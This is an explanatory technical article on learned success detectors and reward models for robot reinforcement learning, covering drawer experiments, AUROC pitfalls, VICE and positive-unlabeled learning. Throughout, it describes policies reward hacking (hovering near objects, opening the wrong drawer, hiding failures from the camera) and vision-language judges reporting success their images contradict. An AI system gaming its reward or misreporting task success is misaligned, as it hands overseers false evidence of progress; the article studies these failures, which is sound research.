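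For GPT-5 and the Gemini models, most failures were reward hacking. For SOLE-R1, most were signal-limited, with the arm hovering near an object or tapping a handle repeatedly while the predicted progress stayed low. Making a detector stricter may reduce exploitation but leave a policy with even less to learn from.

The policies started from random movements, so high perceived success at the end of training is good evidence that training led them to states that score well. But the measure uses the highest prediction in each attempt, so a mistaken high score in one frame can make a whole attempt look successful.

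The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main error. The table gives each error's share of each model's failures.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the available view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credit for a promising appearance, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
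| Reported success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The last two named errors in the table, giving credit for appearance and reporting success that the images contradict, are the most likely to produce false positives. Together they account for 60% of GPT-5's failures and 24% of SOLE-R1's. When SOLE-R1 gave credit for appearance, it usually assigned a moderate score rather than confidently reporting that the task was complete.

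The paper gives 100 attempts in total but not the number for each model, so the precision of these shares is uncertain. If each model had 25 failures, the standard errors would be about 10 percentage points for GPT-5's 42% and 6 for SOLE-R1's 9%. The 33-point gap between them would be nearly three times its standard error of about 11, but the differences between GPT-5 and the two Gemini models would be too small to interpret. The people who sorted the errors had also built one of the models, and sorting requires judgement, for example about whether a gripper near a handle is an appearance error or a reported grasp.

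SOLE-R1's training data normally includes simulated attempts made by inserting random movements into good demonstrations. When Schroeder and colleagues removed these real failures and kept only near-expert videos, some with sections played backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. Policies hovered near the target, lined objects up without completing the task, or hid the failure from view. Removing the written reasoning that SOLE-R1 produces before each score instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and more failures were signal-limited.

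### Errors about which object is meant

A robot can perform the right action on the wrong object. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward gave its top score to mistakes such as picking up the wrong object, which ended episodes early. They trained π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on a real arm for 10,000 steps, or at most 45 minutes. Robometer supplied the reward and ended attempts in one run, and RoboReward did both in another. They measured success over 20 trials.

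| Task | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The starting policy already moved the wrong objects sometimes, so training could reinforce these attempts. In the two-stage task, the detector also decided when the robot moved to the next stage, and the paper attributes RoboReward's lack of improvement to inaccurate rewards and unreliable transitions. A false positive in the first stage would send the robot to the second before it had finished the first.

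RoboReward's scoring rules assign 1 out of 5 when the robot handles the wrong object. Its training data also includes videos with changed instructions to target this kind of error. The reported mistakes suggest that such examples don't guarantee correct judgements in a new scene.

Liang and colleagues describe these false positives but do not count them or show how their frequency changed during training. RoboReward still raised success from 20% to 55% on the one-stage task, so its scores must have been useful much of the time. The comparison used the smaller RoboReward model, which has four billion parameters and had an error of 0.845 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 0.665 for the larger model. RoboReward's training labels describe the end of a video, but this experiment also used its scores to decide when to stop an attempt.

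The closest measurement in the paper uses successful demonstrations rather than a policy's attempts. The researchers paired each demonstration video with every instruction in a sample of tasks and calculated the reward for each pair. Robometer concentrated its reward on the matching pairs more than the other models did, which shows that it can tell apart videos of different tasks. A policy's mistakes may be much harder to distinguish from successes when two similar objects are next to each other. In *CriticHack*, for example, Robometer's AUROC was near chance for wrong-drawer attempts.

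## When true success and exploitation rise together

For the drawer-opening task in their 2026 preprint, Luo and colleagues counted what the robot did before and after training, independently of the detector, and compared the learned rewards with a correct one. Most of the published cases lack these checks. True success and wrong-object failures rose together.

### The drawer experiment

A simulated robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet whose upper drawer starts partly open. The researchers classify each attempt using the simulator's drawer positions, which the reward models never receive. An attempt is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. All remaining attempts are classed as "other failures", and in most of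 them little happened.

The robot runs a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from 167 demonstrations and never trained on a learned reward. In 512 evaluation attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

Each training run then used 5,040 new attempts to adjust all 251.7 million parameters of the network that removes the noise. The runs differed in random seed and in the reward, which the policy received once, at the end of each attempt. With Robometer, the reward was the model's success probability at the last of eight frames. With RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two RoboReward models, it was the expected score on the model's 1-to-5 scale, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The control runs used the simulator's completion signal, which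 was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

The researchers evaluated every final policy on the same 512 random seeds. The table gives changes from the starting policy in percentage points, with 95% intervals that allow for variation between runs and between seeds. Where an interval is slightly lopsided, the table gives its larger side.

| Starting policy and reward | Runs | True success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
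|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 | +15.7 ± 3.8 |
| Demonstrations only, RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 | +14.7 ± 4.0 |
| Demonstrations only, completion signal | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 | +5.0 ± 4.6 |
| Warm start, Robometer | 5 | +8.4 ± 3.6 | +3.8 ± 3.0 | +6.6 ± 3.4 |
| Warm start, completion signal | 3 | +13.3 ± 3.7 | −1.6 ± 2.9 | +0.3 ± 3.3 |

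Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4% and the rate of wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training with the completion signal produced at least as much success and left the rate of wrong-object failures about the same. Since the starting policy, training algorithm and number of attempts were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

All five Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points, while the five completion runs changed them by −0.4 to +4.1 points. If the reward made no difference, a separation this complete would occur in only two of the 252 equally likely ways to split ten runs into two groups of five (p = 0.008). Three more runs per reward on another machine also separated completely by reward. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures than the completion signal.

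The "warm start" in the table is a second policy, on a different cabinet layout, that earlier experiments had already trained with RoboReward-8B and Robometer. Robometer also raised both true success and wrong-object failures for this policy, but by less, and in two of the five runs the increase in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. The earlier training may have already produced some of the effect. In a small evaluation during those experiments, one Robometer-weighted update had raised the policy's wrong-object failures from 1 to 7 in 32 attempts.

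The last column covers cases that the definition of a wrong-object failure misses. That definition requires the task to fail, so a robot that opens both drawers counts as a success. Over the eight Robometer runs, attempts that opened only the middle drawer rose by 4.8 points, and successes that also opened the upper drawer rose by 5.1. About half of the apparent gain in success therefore came from attempts in which the robot also opened the wrong drawer. With the completion signal, these increases were 10.8 and 3.7 points.

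### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran policies from the simulation, without further training, on a physical Franka Research 3 arm in front of a full-scale replica of the simulated cabinet. They ran 120 trials of the starting policy and 40 trials of each of three Robometer-trained and three completion-trained policies. The trials ran in rounds, in random order within each round, so a gradual change in the equipment would have affected all the conditions. Success here required opening the middle drawer at least 6 cm, and a wrong-object failure meant pulling the upper drawer more than 2 cm further without success.

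| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 13 | 10 | 97 | 120 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 | 70 | 120 |
| Trained on the completion signal | 24 | 12 | 84 | 120 |

The rate of wrong-object failures was 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. The researchers had chosen this difference as their main result before the first trial. It is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0, so it is fairly clear that Robometer training led to more of these failures, but not how many more. The increase in success is less certain, because Robometer-trained policies succeeded 6.7 ± 9.2 points more often than the starting policy, an interval that includes no improvement.

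Robometer made the same error on real images. On videos of the starting policy's 120 trials, it gave average scores of 0.59 to the ten wrong-object failures, 0.34 to the thirteen successes and 0.01 to the rest.

An earlier hardware test compared the warm-start policy with only one trained policy per reward, running 40 trials of each. The wrong-object failure rate was 22.5% for the warm-start policy, 37.5% after Robometer training, and 17.5% after completion training. Success fell from 30% to 25% after Robometer training. None of these changes is statistically significant.

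The evidence is still narrow. The preprint covers two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and stacking cubes, with one to eight full training runs per reward. The hardware trials cover only the drawer, and those policies learned in simulation, so nobody has yet observed the effect develop during training on a real robot. The size of the increase probably also depends on the setup. The upper drawer started ajar, and the starting policy mistakenly opened it further in about one attempt in seven. Luo and colleagues picked the cabinet layout from twelve candidates because the starting policy succeeded there sometimes but not always. If the starting policy almost never touched the wrong drawer, training would have much less of this error to amplify.

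### How the AUROC hides the problem

An engineer choosing a reward model would normally check how well it separates successes from failures, and some experimental evidence supports this. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of differing quality, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the resulting policy. However, they compared only checkpoints from one model's training and the untrained original, and they measured policies by success rate. This comparison can show that a better reward model leads to more success, but not which failures also become more common.

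Robometer would pass the check on the drawer task because its AUROC over all of the starting policy's attempts is 0.850. Its AUROC against wrong-object failures is near chance, at 0.539, but the overall figure is still high because its AUROC against the other failures is 0.914.

The overall AUROC is an average of the figures for the two kinds of failure, weighted by how many there are of each. If W is the number of wrong-object failures and N the number of other failures, then

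AUROC(all failures) = λ · AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(other), with λ = W/(W + N).

This is exact because the AUROC is a share of pairs. The starting policy's 512 attempts contain 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Pairing each success with each failure gives 88 × 424 = 37,312 pairs, and 6,336 of them involve a wrong-object failure. So λ is 72/424, or 0.17, and the weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

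Wrong-object failures have a small weight in the overall AUROC, which limits how much they can affect it. The AUROC would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored every one below every success. An engineer can't tell from an overall AUROC of 0.85 alone whether the detector distinguishes one drawer from another.

The warm-start experiments come closer to the bad extreme. Across 20,992 attempts by the starting policy and by policies at various stages of training, Robometer's AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually gave opening the wrong drawer a higher score than a success. The overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

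To test whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names, the researchers rescored 3,584 stored attempts, changing only the instruction. The table gives the average success probability.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
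| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task in the instruction, but very little on which drawer it names. Every score falls close to zero when the instruction is about a cup, but when it names the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer score higher than those that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B has the same weakness. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

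Robometer's training did include wrong instructions. Liang and colleagues paired videos of different tasks, gave the model the instruction for one of them, and set the target progress for the other to zero. Half of these pairs came from the same dataset, so that the model could not rely on differences in background. But the procedure does not require the two videos to show the same action on neighbouring objects. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

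### Why rising success gives no warning

Engineers also watch whether the robot gets better at its task during training, and on the drawer task it did in every run. Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts an average score of 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures averaged 0.61. Both outcomes scored far above the overall average, so the reweighting formula predicts that both will become more common. They can grow together because about 69% of the initial attempts were other failures that training could replace.

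The warm-start runs show this replacement directly, because the researchers compared attempts on the same seed before and after training. Of the 2,560 pairs from the five Robometer runs, 302 changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Changes between the two high-scoring outcomes were rarer and nearly cancelled out, as 45 successes became wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

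Stopping early wouldn't have avoided the problem. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, the warm-start policy's success rate had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and its rate of wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. The engineer would have seen the success rate improve at every checkpoint.

A comparison with the completion signal would reveal a shortfall in success. Over all eight runs per reward on the first layout, success rose 4.5 ± 3.3 points less with Robometer than with the completion signal. But people usually use a learned reward because they have no completion signal, and the success rate alone doesn't show that it could have been higher.

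### Robometer's own recipe and its success trigger

The experiments so far used only Robometer's success probability at the end of an attempt. The recipe that Liang and colleagues published for training on a real robot also uses Robometer's predicted progress, a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the policy receives −1 plus the predicted progress. When the success probability exceeds 0.6, the −1 becomes 0 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 240 steps. The policy thus loses less reward per step as the predicted progress rises, and it can stop the losses by pushing the success probability above 0.6.

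This worked well in Liang and colleagues' own test, in which a robot arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. In an appendix, they count the success verdicts during training. RoboReward gave 45 false positives and 6 true positives, a precision of 12%. Robometer gave 18 true positives and no false positives, but with so few verdicts, its long-run share of false positives could still be as high as about 15%.

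The trigger did much worse on the drawers. Luo and colleagues applied it to 4,464 stored attempts from a simpler version of their experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences and left the policy otherwise unchanged.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share that set off the trigger | Average step at which it fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,009 | 73.4% | 295 |
| Wrong-object failure | 1,130 | 89.4% | 236 |
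| Other failure | 1,325 | 1.6% | 297 |

The trigger fired on a larger share of wrong-object failures than of real successes, and about 41% of all its firings in this collection were false. It also fired about 59 steps earlier on average on the wrong drawer, though the timing is coarse because Robometer scored only eight frames per attempt. If predicted progress is 0.5, each extra step lowers the total reward by half a point, so ending 59 steps sooner avoids losing about 30 points, while the success step adds only one. As a result, the recipe's total reward ranked a random wrong-object failure above a random success about 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the success probability at the last frame.

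The results may differ from those of the bowl test because the wrong objects there were different kinds of object, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Luo and colleagues also trained three policies on the recipe's total reward, starting from the policy that had learned only from demonstrations. Success rose by 5.7 ± 3.2 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1 ± 3.4, close to the RoboReward-8B results. Their setup differed from the recipe in that the simulated episodes ran to their full length, the trigger affected only the reward calculation, and the policy received the total at the end instead of a reward at every step. On a real robot, a false trigger would also end the attempt early, so the robot could not go on to open the right drawer.

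### When optimization goes further

Success does not keep rising indefinitely, as the version of the experiment with 24 noise sequences shows. The policy's network stays fixed, and each noise sequence makes it act in a characteristic way. All 24 are equally likely to be chosen at first, and training then shifts the choice towards those that earn the most reward. By the end, the choice was typically about as narrow as an even split among three sequences.

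The table adds up the results of five such runs, with 224 evaluation attempts for each condition.

| Condition | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43 (19%) | 41 (18%) |
| After training on Robometer | 15 (7%) | 187 (83%) |
| After training on the completion signal | 173 (77%) | 10 (4%) |

Robometer training lowered the number of successes in all five runs, and in three of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. The average Robometer score rose from 0.30–0.41 to 0.71–0.81 across the five runs. Sequences that reliably opened the middle drawer were available from the start, since training on the completion signal found them.

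These runs used the same underlying network as the warm-start policy, and Robometer also tended to score the wrong drawer above the right one for that policy. Yet success rose when training adjusted the whole network and fell when it only chose among the sequences. This fits the earlier worked example, in which true success falls once optimization is strong. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that optimization strength caused the difference.

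## Retraining the classifier on states the policy visits

Robometer stayed fixed during the drawer experiments while the policy's attempts changed. An engineer training a success classifier for a single task can instead keep training it alongside the policy. If the robot starts leaving the mug in front of the coaster, the engineer can add images of that state to the classifier's training data as failures, and the reward for reaching it should fall. It is hard to choose which of the policy's states to label as failures when nobody checks them.

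### Choosing the negatives in advance

Several successful robot systems avoid retraining the classifier by collecting every negative example before policy training starts. In the 2024 system HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues trained each task's classifier on 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, plus examples where it made mistakes, and then left it unchanged.

Policies trained this way succeeded in 100% of evaluation attempts on every task, including several that had been very hard for robots. For example, a policy that only imitated human demonstrations succeeded 29% of the time at inserting a memory module into a motherboard. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took six.

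The classifier's task was probably easier than a typical success detector's, because a person kept the policy close to familiar states. Each run started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from a store of demonstrations and human corrections. An operator watched the robot and took over when it got stuck or reached a bad state. A policy that starts from random movements and trains unattended has many more chances to reach states that are missing from the classifier's training data.

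*PAKT* (2026), which teaches robots by physical guidance and then reinforcement learning, also freezes its classifier before training. The operator holds down a button while the task is complete, and the software labels those frames as successes and all others as failures. Each task has about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. Many of the negatives are deliberate near misses, such as a partly inserted or crooked part, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. According to the paper, these examples reduce false positives during training.

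Both recipes still depend on a person anticipating the failures the policy will find. Collecting more negatives after someone notices a false positive helps, but by then the policy may have been exploiting it for some time.

### VICE, step by step

VICE, the 2018 method of Fu and colleagues, takes its negatives from the policy instead. It runs as a loop:

1. A person supplies examples of states in which the task is done. No examples of failure are needed.
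2. The robot runs its current policy, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The software labels all of these states as failures, without checking them, and trains the classifier to tell them apart from the success examples.
4. The updated classifier supplies the rewards.
5. The reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy on those rewards, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose the classifier initially gives a score of 0.95 to images of a mug in front of the coaster. The policy learns to leave the mug there, so these images appear often among the new negatives. After some retraining their score is close to zero, and the policy has to find another source of reward. If it finds another false positive, the process repeats. Retraining therefore concentrates its corrections on the states the policy visits most, where false positives do the most damage.

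### What the ideal classifier does

The effect of labelling everything as a failure follows from the classifier's loss. Suppose each training batch contains equal numbers of success examples and policy states, which is what "balanced" means here. Write p_examples(s) for the share of the examples that are state s, and p_policy(s) for its share of the policy's states. The part of the cross-entropy loss that depends on the score D(s) is then proportional to

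−p_examples(s) · log D(s) − p_policy(s) · log(1 − D(s)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p_examples(s)/D(s) = p_policy(s)/(1 − D(s)), and solving for D(s) gives

D(s) = p_examples(s) / (p_examples(s) + p_policy(s)).

The ideal classifier's score therefore measures how common a state is among the examples relative to the states the policy visits, and only indirectly the probability of success.

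An invented version of the mug task shows how this affects rewards. For simplicity, only the final image of each attempt counts. Suppose 99% of the success examples show the mug on the coaster, and the other 1% are mislabelled images that show it in front of the coaster.

| Stage of training | Policy's images: mug in front | Policy's images: mug on coaster | Score in front | Score on coaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
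| Policy rarely reaches either | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Policy exploits the false positive | 40% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Policy succeeds half the time | 1% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Policy matches the examples | 1% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Once the policy exploits the false positive, retraining lowers the false positive's score from 0.91 to 0.02, while real success still scores 0.98. The policy then has a strong reason to switch to the real task. But as it starts to succeed, the score for success falls too, reaching 0.50 when the policy puts the mug on the coaster as often as the examples show it there.

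If nobody had mislabelled any images, the score in front of the coaster would be zero from the policy's first visit on. Before that visit, the state appears in neither dataset, so the formula gives 0/0 and the network's score there could be anything. VICE corrects such scores only in states the policy visits.

### Building the policy into the classifier

VICE's classifier doesn't look at states alone. It judges pairs of a state s and an action a, and its formula contains the policy's own probability of choosing that action:

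D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

The network learns only f. The software already knows π(a|s), so it puts in the current value. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π(a|s), this simplifies to

f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The second term is larger for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so it acts as the bonus for random behaviour found in many reinforcement-learning algorithms, while f acts as the task reward. Singh and colleagues summarize the result as follows: if the alternating training converges, f recovers the logarithm of the probability that the task is done. Before convergence, f is still trained with every policy state labelled as a failure, so frequent visits to a state that is missing from the examples lower f for that state.

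The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce convincing fake images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Luo and colleagues describe VICE in these terms in SERL, their 2024 software package, with the policy as the generator and the success classifier as the discriminator. The comparison also explains the final row of the table. GAN training has succeeded when the discriminator can only guess, because the fake images then match the real ones. When the classifier in VICE can only guess, the policy's states match the success examples, but the reward no longer distinguishes between them and can't correct the policy if it drifts.

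### VICE's own experiments

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to find its way through a small maze using overhead images. The other two were the crawling four-legged robot and the arm pushing a cylinder, on which a fixed classifier had failed. They supplied 1,000 success states for the maze, 500 for the crawling robot and 10,000 for the arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs when the objective was to be at the goal at every step.

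| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Crawling robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The methods ranked in the same order when the objective was to reach the goal at least once. The maze result is weak because the runs varied by about as much as the gap between VICE and the fixed classifier. In the pushing task, the runs barely differed from one another, so the improvement is clear.

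VICE also beat the true reward on the two harder tasks. Removing false positives can't explain this, because the true reward has none. The true reward was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 everywhere else, so it gave the robot no guidance until the robot reached that region by chance. VICE's classifier gave graded scores, and on the pushing task VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on distances. Some of VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier may therefore come from better guidance. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of removing false positives, because they measure where the robot ended up, not how many false positives it reached on the way.

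### Taking negatives from the replay buffer

The original VICE learned only from the current policy's attempts and discarded them after each update. Singh and colleagues point out that this takes millions of samples, which is impractical on a real robot. Their version reuses old experience, sampling the classifier's negatives from the replay buffer, which contains states from every earlier version of the policy.

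In principle, old states should receive importance weights, which count a state more if the current policy reaches it more often than the earlier policies did. Singh and colleagues omit these weights, citing earlier work that found them unnecessary in theory and practice. Their success examples also don't need to include actions. A person can provide just a photograph of a mug on a coaster, and the software fills in an action sampled from the current policy.

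Without the weights, the classifier compares the examples with the policy's whole history, which slows the correction. In the mug example, suppose the buffer holds 10,000 final images, of which the current policy produced the latest 1,000. If that policy leaves the mug in front of the coaster 40% of the time and earlier ones never did, this state makes up 4% of the buffer. Its ideal score is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.20, compared with 0.02 if the classifier trained on the latest images alone.

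In return, a buffer keeps old failures among the negatives, so the score of a state the policy has stopped visiting recovers much more slowly than in the earlier table. There, the score in front of the coaster climbed from 0.02 back to 0.50 once the policy stopped going there, because the newest data hardly contained that state. The policy could then return to it, and the cycle could repeat.

The buffer also delays the loss of reward for real successes. If the latest 1,000 images are 99% successes and the other 9,000 contain none, successes make up about 10% of the buffer and still score 0.91. After 9,000 more attempts at the same success rate, the score falls to about 0.66. The mislabelling may therefore do little harm in a run that stops soon after the policy starts succeeding.

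### Few examples, many negatives

On the real robot, Singh and colleagues provided 80 success images per task, and the mug task produced about 6,200 states. If the classifier trained on all of these images with equal weight, the ideal score for a success that was as common among the policy's states as among the examples would be 80/(80 + 6,200), or about 0.01, instead of 0.5. Batches with equal numbers from each class prevent this, but the classifier then sees each success image about 78 times as often as each of the policy's images. A network can easily memorize 80 images shown this often. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE typically needs a large set of positive examples to prevent this kind of overfitting, because the set never grows during training.

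Retraining can miss rare false positives. A state that the robot has reached once among 6,200 has about a 2% chance of appearing in a batch with 128 negatives. The team tried 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates after every 1,000 steps in simulation, and 10 worked well in nearly all cases. With 10 updates, a state reached once has about a 19% chance of being used in that round. The policy may collect the reward several times before the classifier stops labelling the state a success.

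Too few classifier updates leave false positives uncorrected as the policy changes, while too many can teach the classifier to separate the examples from everything the policy does. Each update also changes the scores that the critic uses to estimate future reward. Recomputing the rewards of old steps helps, but the critic's estimates still take time to adjust.

In simulation, with only 10 success images per task, off-policy VICE learned to push a mug onto a coaster in all five runs. It learned to open a cabinet door in some runs and failed in others. The fixed classifier failed on the door in all but one run. The table gives the real-robot results over ten trials per task.

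| Task | Fixed classifier | Off-policy VICE |
|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot on a shelf | 0% | 60% |

VICE solved the mug task in simulation but failed every trial of it on the real robot. Adding a few dozen human labels during training raised the success rate to 100% on all three tasks, which suggests that mined negatives weren't enough when success examples were scarce. With ten trials per task, VICE's 60% on the bookshelf task could easily reflect a true rate of 40% or 80%, but the gap between 0% and 100% on the cloth task is too large to come from chance in the trials alone.

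### When successes count as failures

Once the policy puts the mug on the coaster, VICE labels that image as a failure too. The classifier then receives nearly identical images with opposite labels. If it can't tell them apart, the best it can do is output 0.5, as in the table.

A large network can often tell the success examples from the policy's own successes. If someone photographed the examples in the morning and the robot trains in the afternoon, the classifier can separate the examples from the policy's states perfectly by the light on the table, giving 0.99 to every example and 0.01 to everything the policy does. With the reward log D, each step then earns about −4.6, whether the mug is on the coaster or on the floor. This is worse than a score of 0.5 for successes, because the reward no longer guides the policy toward success.

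Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, observed this in a closely related method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to separate an expert's demonstrations from the policy's behaviour and rewards the policy for looking like the expert. Like VICE, it labels everything the policy does as negative, though its positive examples are whole demonstrations instead of final outcomes.

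In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a toy banana out of a tray. Xu and Denil tracked the classifier's scores on four sets of states: the expert demonstrations used for training, held-out demonstrations by the same expert, failures, and the policy's own attempts. The classifier accepted the training demonstrations throughout and rejected the failures. But as the policy improved, the classifier accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out demonstrations, which were also real successes, because it had learned to recognize particular recordings rather than the lifted banana.

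Without strong data augmentation, such as randomly cropping and flipping the images, GAIL overfitted from the start on the lifting task and the policy learned nothing. With augmentation, the policy learned to lift. But on the harder task of stacking one cube on another, the classifier still began to overfit at around 10 million steps.

### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil propose treating the policy's states as unlabeled instead of as failures. They assume the states are a mixture of successes and failures, and that we know the proportion of each but not which states are successes. Learning a classifier from positive examples and such a mixture is called positive-unlabeled learning.

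Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. An ordinary classifier with labelled failures would minimize

η · E_success[−log D] + (1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)].

Nobody has labelled the failures, so the second term looks impossible to compute. But the policy's states consist of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η, so their average loss is a weighted average over the two groups:

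E_policy[−log(1 − D)] = η · E_success[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)].

Moving the success term to the other side gives the missing quantity, and the loss becomes

η · E_examples[−log D] + E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_examples[−log(1 − D)].

The last term offsets the penalty on successes that are included among the negatives. The user-supplied examples stand in for the successes in the policy's data.

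The quantity E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_examples[−log(1 − D)] estimates a loss on failures, which can't be negative. On a finite sample, a flexible network can make the estimate negative, because −log(1 − D) grows without limit as D approaches 1. If the network memorizes the examples and gives each 0.999, the subtracted term at η = 0.5 is about 3.5, and it keeps growing with further memorization. Xu and Denil therefore use what they call the non-negative version. When the estimate falls below zero by more than a small allowance for noise in each batch, the algorithm takes an update that pushes it back up.

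The ideal score under this loss is η · p_examples(s)/p_policy(s), capped at 1. The table shows this score for the mug on the coaster. The examples are clean and all show success, so p_examples is 1 and p_policy is the policy's success rate.

| Policy's success rate | Ordinary VICE-style score | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 | η equal to the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
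| 50% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

With the right η, success keeps its full score however often the policy achieves it, and the false positive in front of the coaster still scores zero. But if η stays at 0.5, the score for success falls back to about a half once the policy nearly always succeeds. Setting η too low can be worse than labelling every state the policy visits as a failure. If the policy succeeds half the time, success scores 0.20 with η at 0.1, compared with 0.67 when every visited state is labelled a failure.

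### What Xu and Denil found

Xu and Denil used the loss in two ways, with five runs for each method and task. In the first, a classifier trained with the loss replaced GAIL's. On lifting the banana, the policy learned much faster than with ordinary GAIL and came close to the expert's performance. On stacking, it fell short of the best possible performance but peaked well above GAIL. The new classifier also kept accepting the unseen expert demonstrations throughout training, which is the strongest evidence that the change in labelling worked as intended.

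The second use addresses exploitation more directly. They first trained a reward model on states labeled with the simulator's true reward, taken from 50 recorded attempts for lifting and 200 for stacking. The attempts came from policies at every stage from random to expert, so the training data included many failures. A policy trained on this reward model still exploited it. In the lifting task, the gripper moved out of the camera's view after dropping the banana, and the model kept predicting a high reward. In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. In a third task, a simulated walking figure stood still in a pose that looked like walking.

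Xu and Denil then added a classifier as a gate. It scores how closely a state resembles those the reward model was trained on, and the policy receives the predicted reward only if that score is above 0.5. The states with true rewards are its positive examples, and the policy's states are the unlabelled mixture. In the lifting case, the gate cut the reward as soon as the gripper left the view.

Policies trained with the non-negative gate lifted the banana about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and they also learned to stack. With a gate that treated all the policy's states as negative, performance improved at first and then declined on both tasks, most clearly on stacking, because the gate gradually came to reject good states along with bad ones.

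They also changed the shapes of the other objects in the tray between the demonstrations and the policy's training, which gave the classifier an easy but irrelevant way to tell the two apart. The non-negative versions again did better than the versions with ordinary negatives in both uses.

### The share of successes has to be known

Xu and Denil's method depends on η, which is unknown in advance and rises as the policy improves. They acknowledge this but keep η fixed and choose it by trying several values. In the lifting task, low values made the classifier reject everything, including the expert's successes, and high values made it accept everything, including failures. A value of 0.5 worked best, though they note that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

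Searching for η this way takes several complete training runs and a reliable way to tell which policy was best. Both are easy to get in a simulator. On a real robot, someone would have to count the successes by hand, and could use those labels to train the classifier instead.

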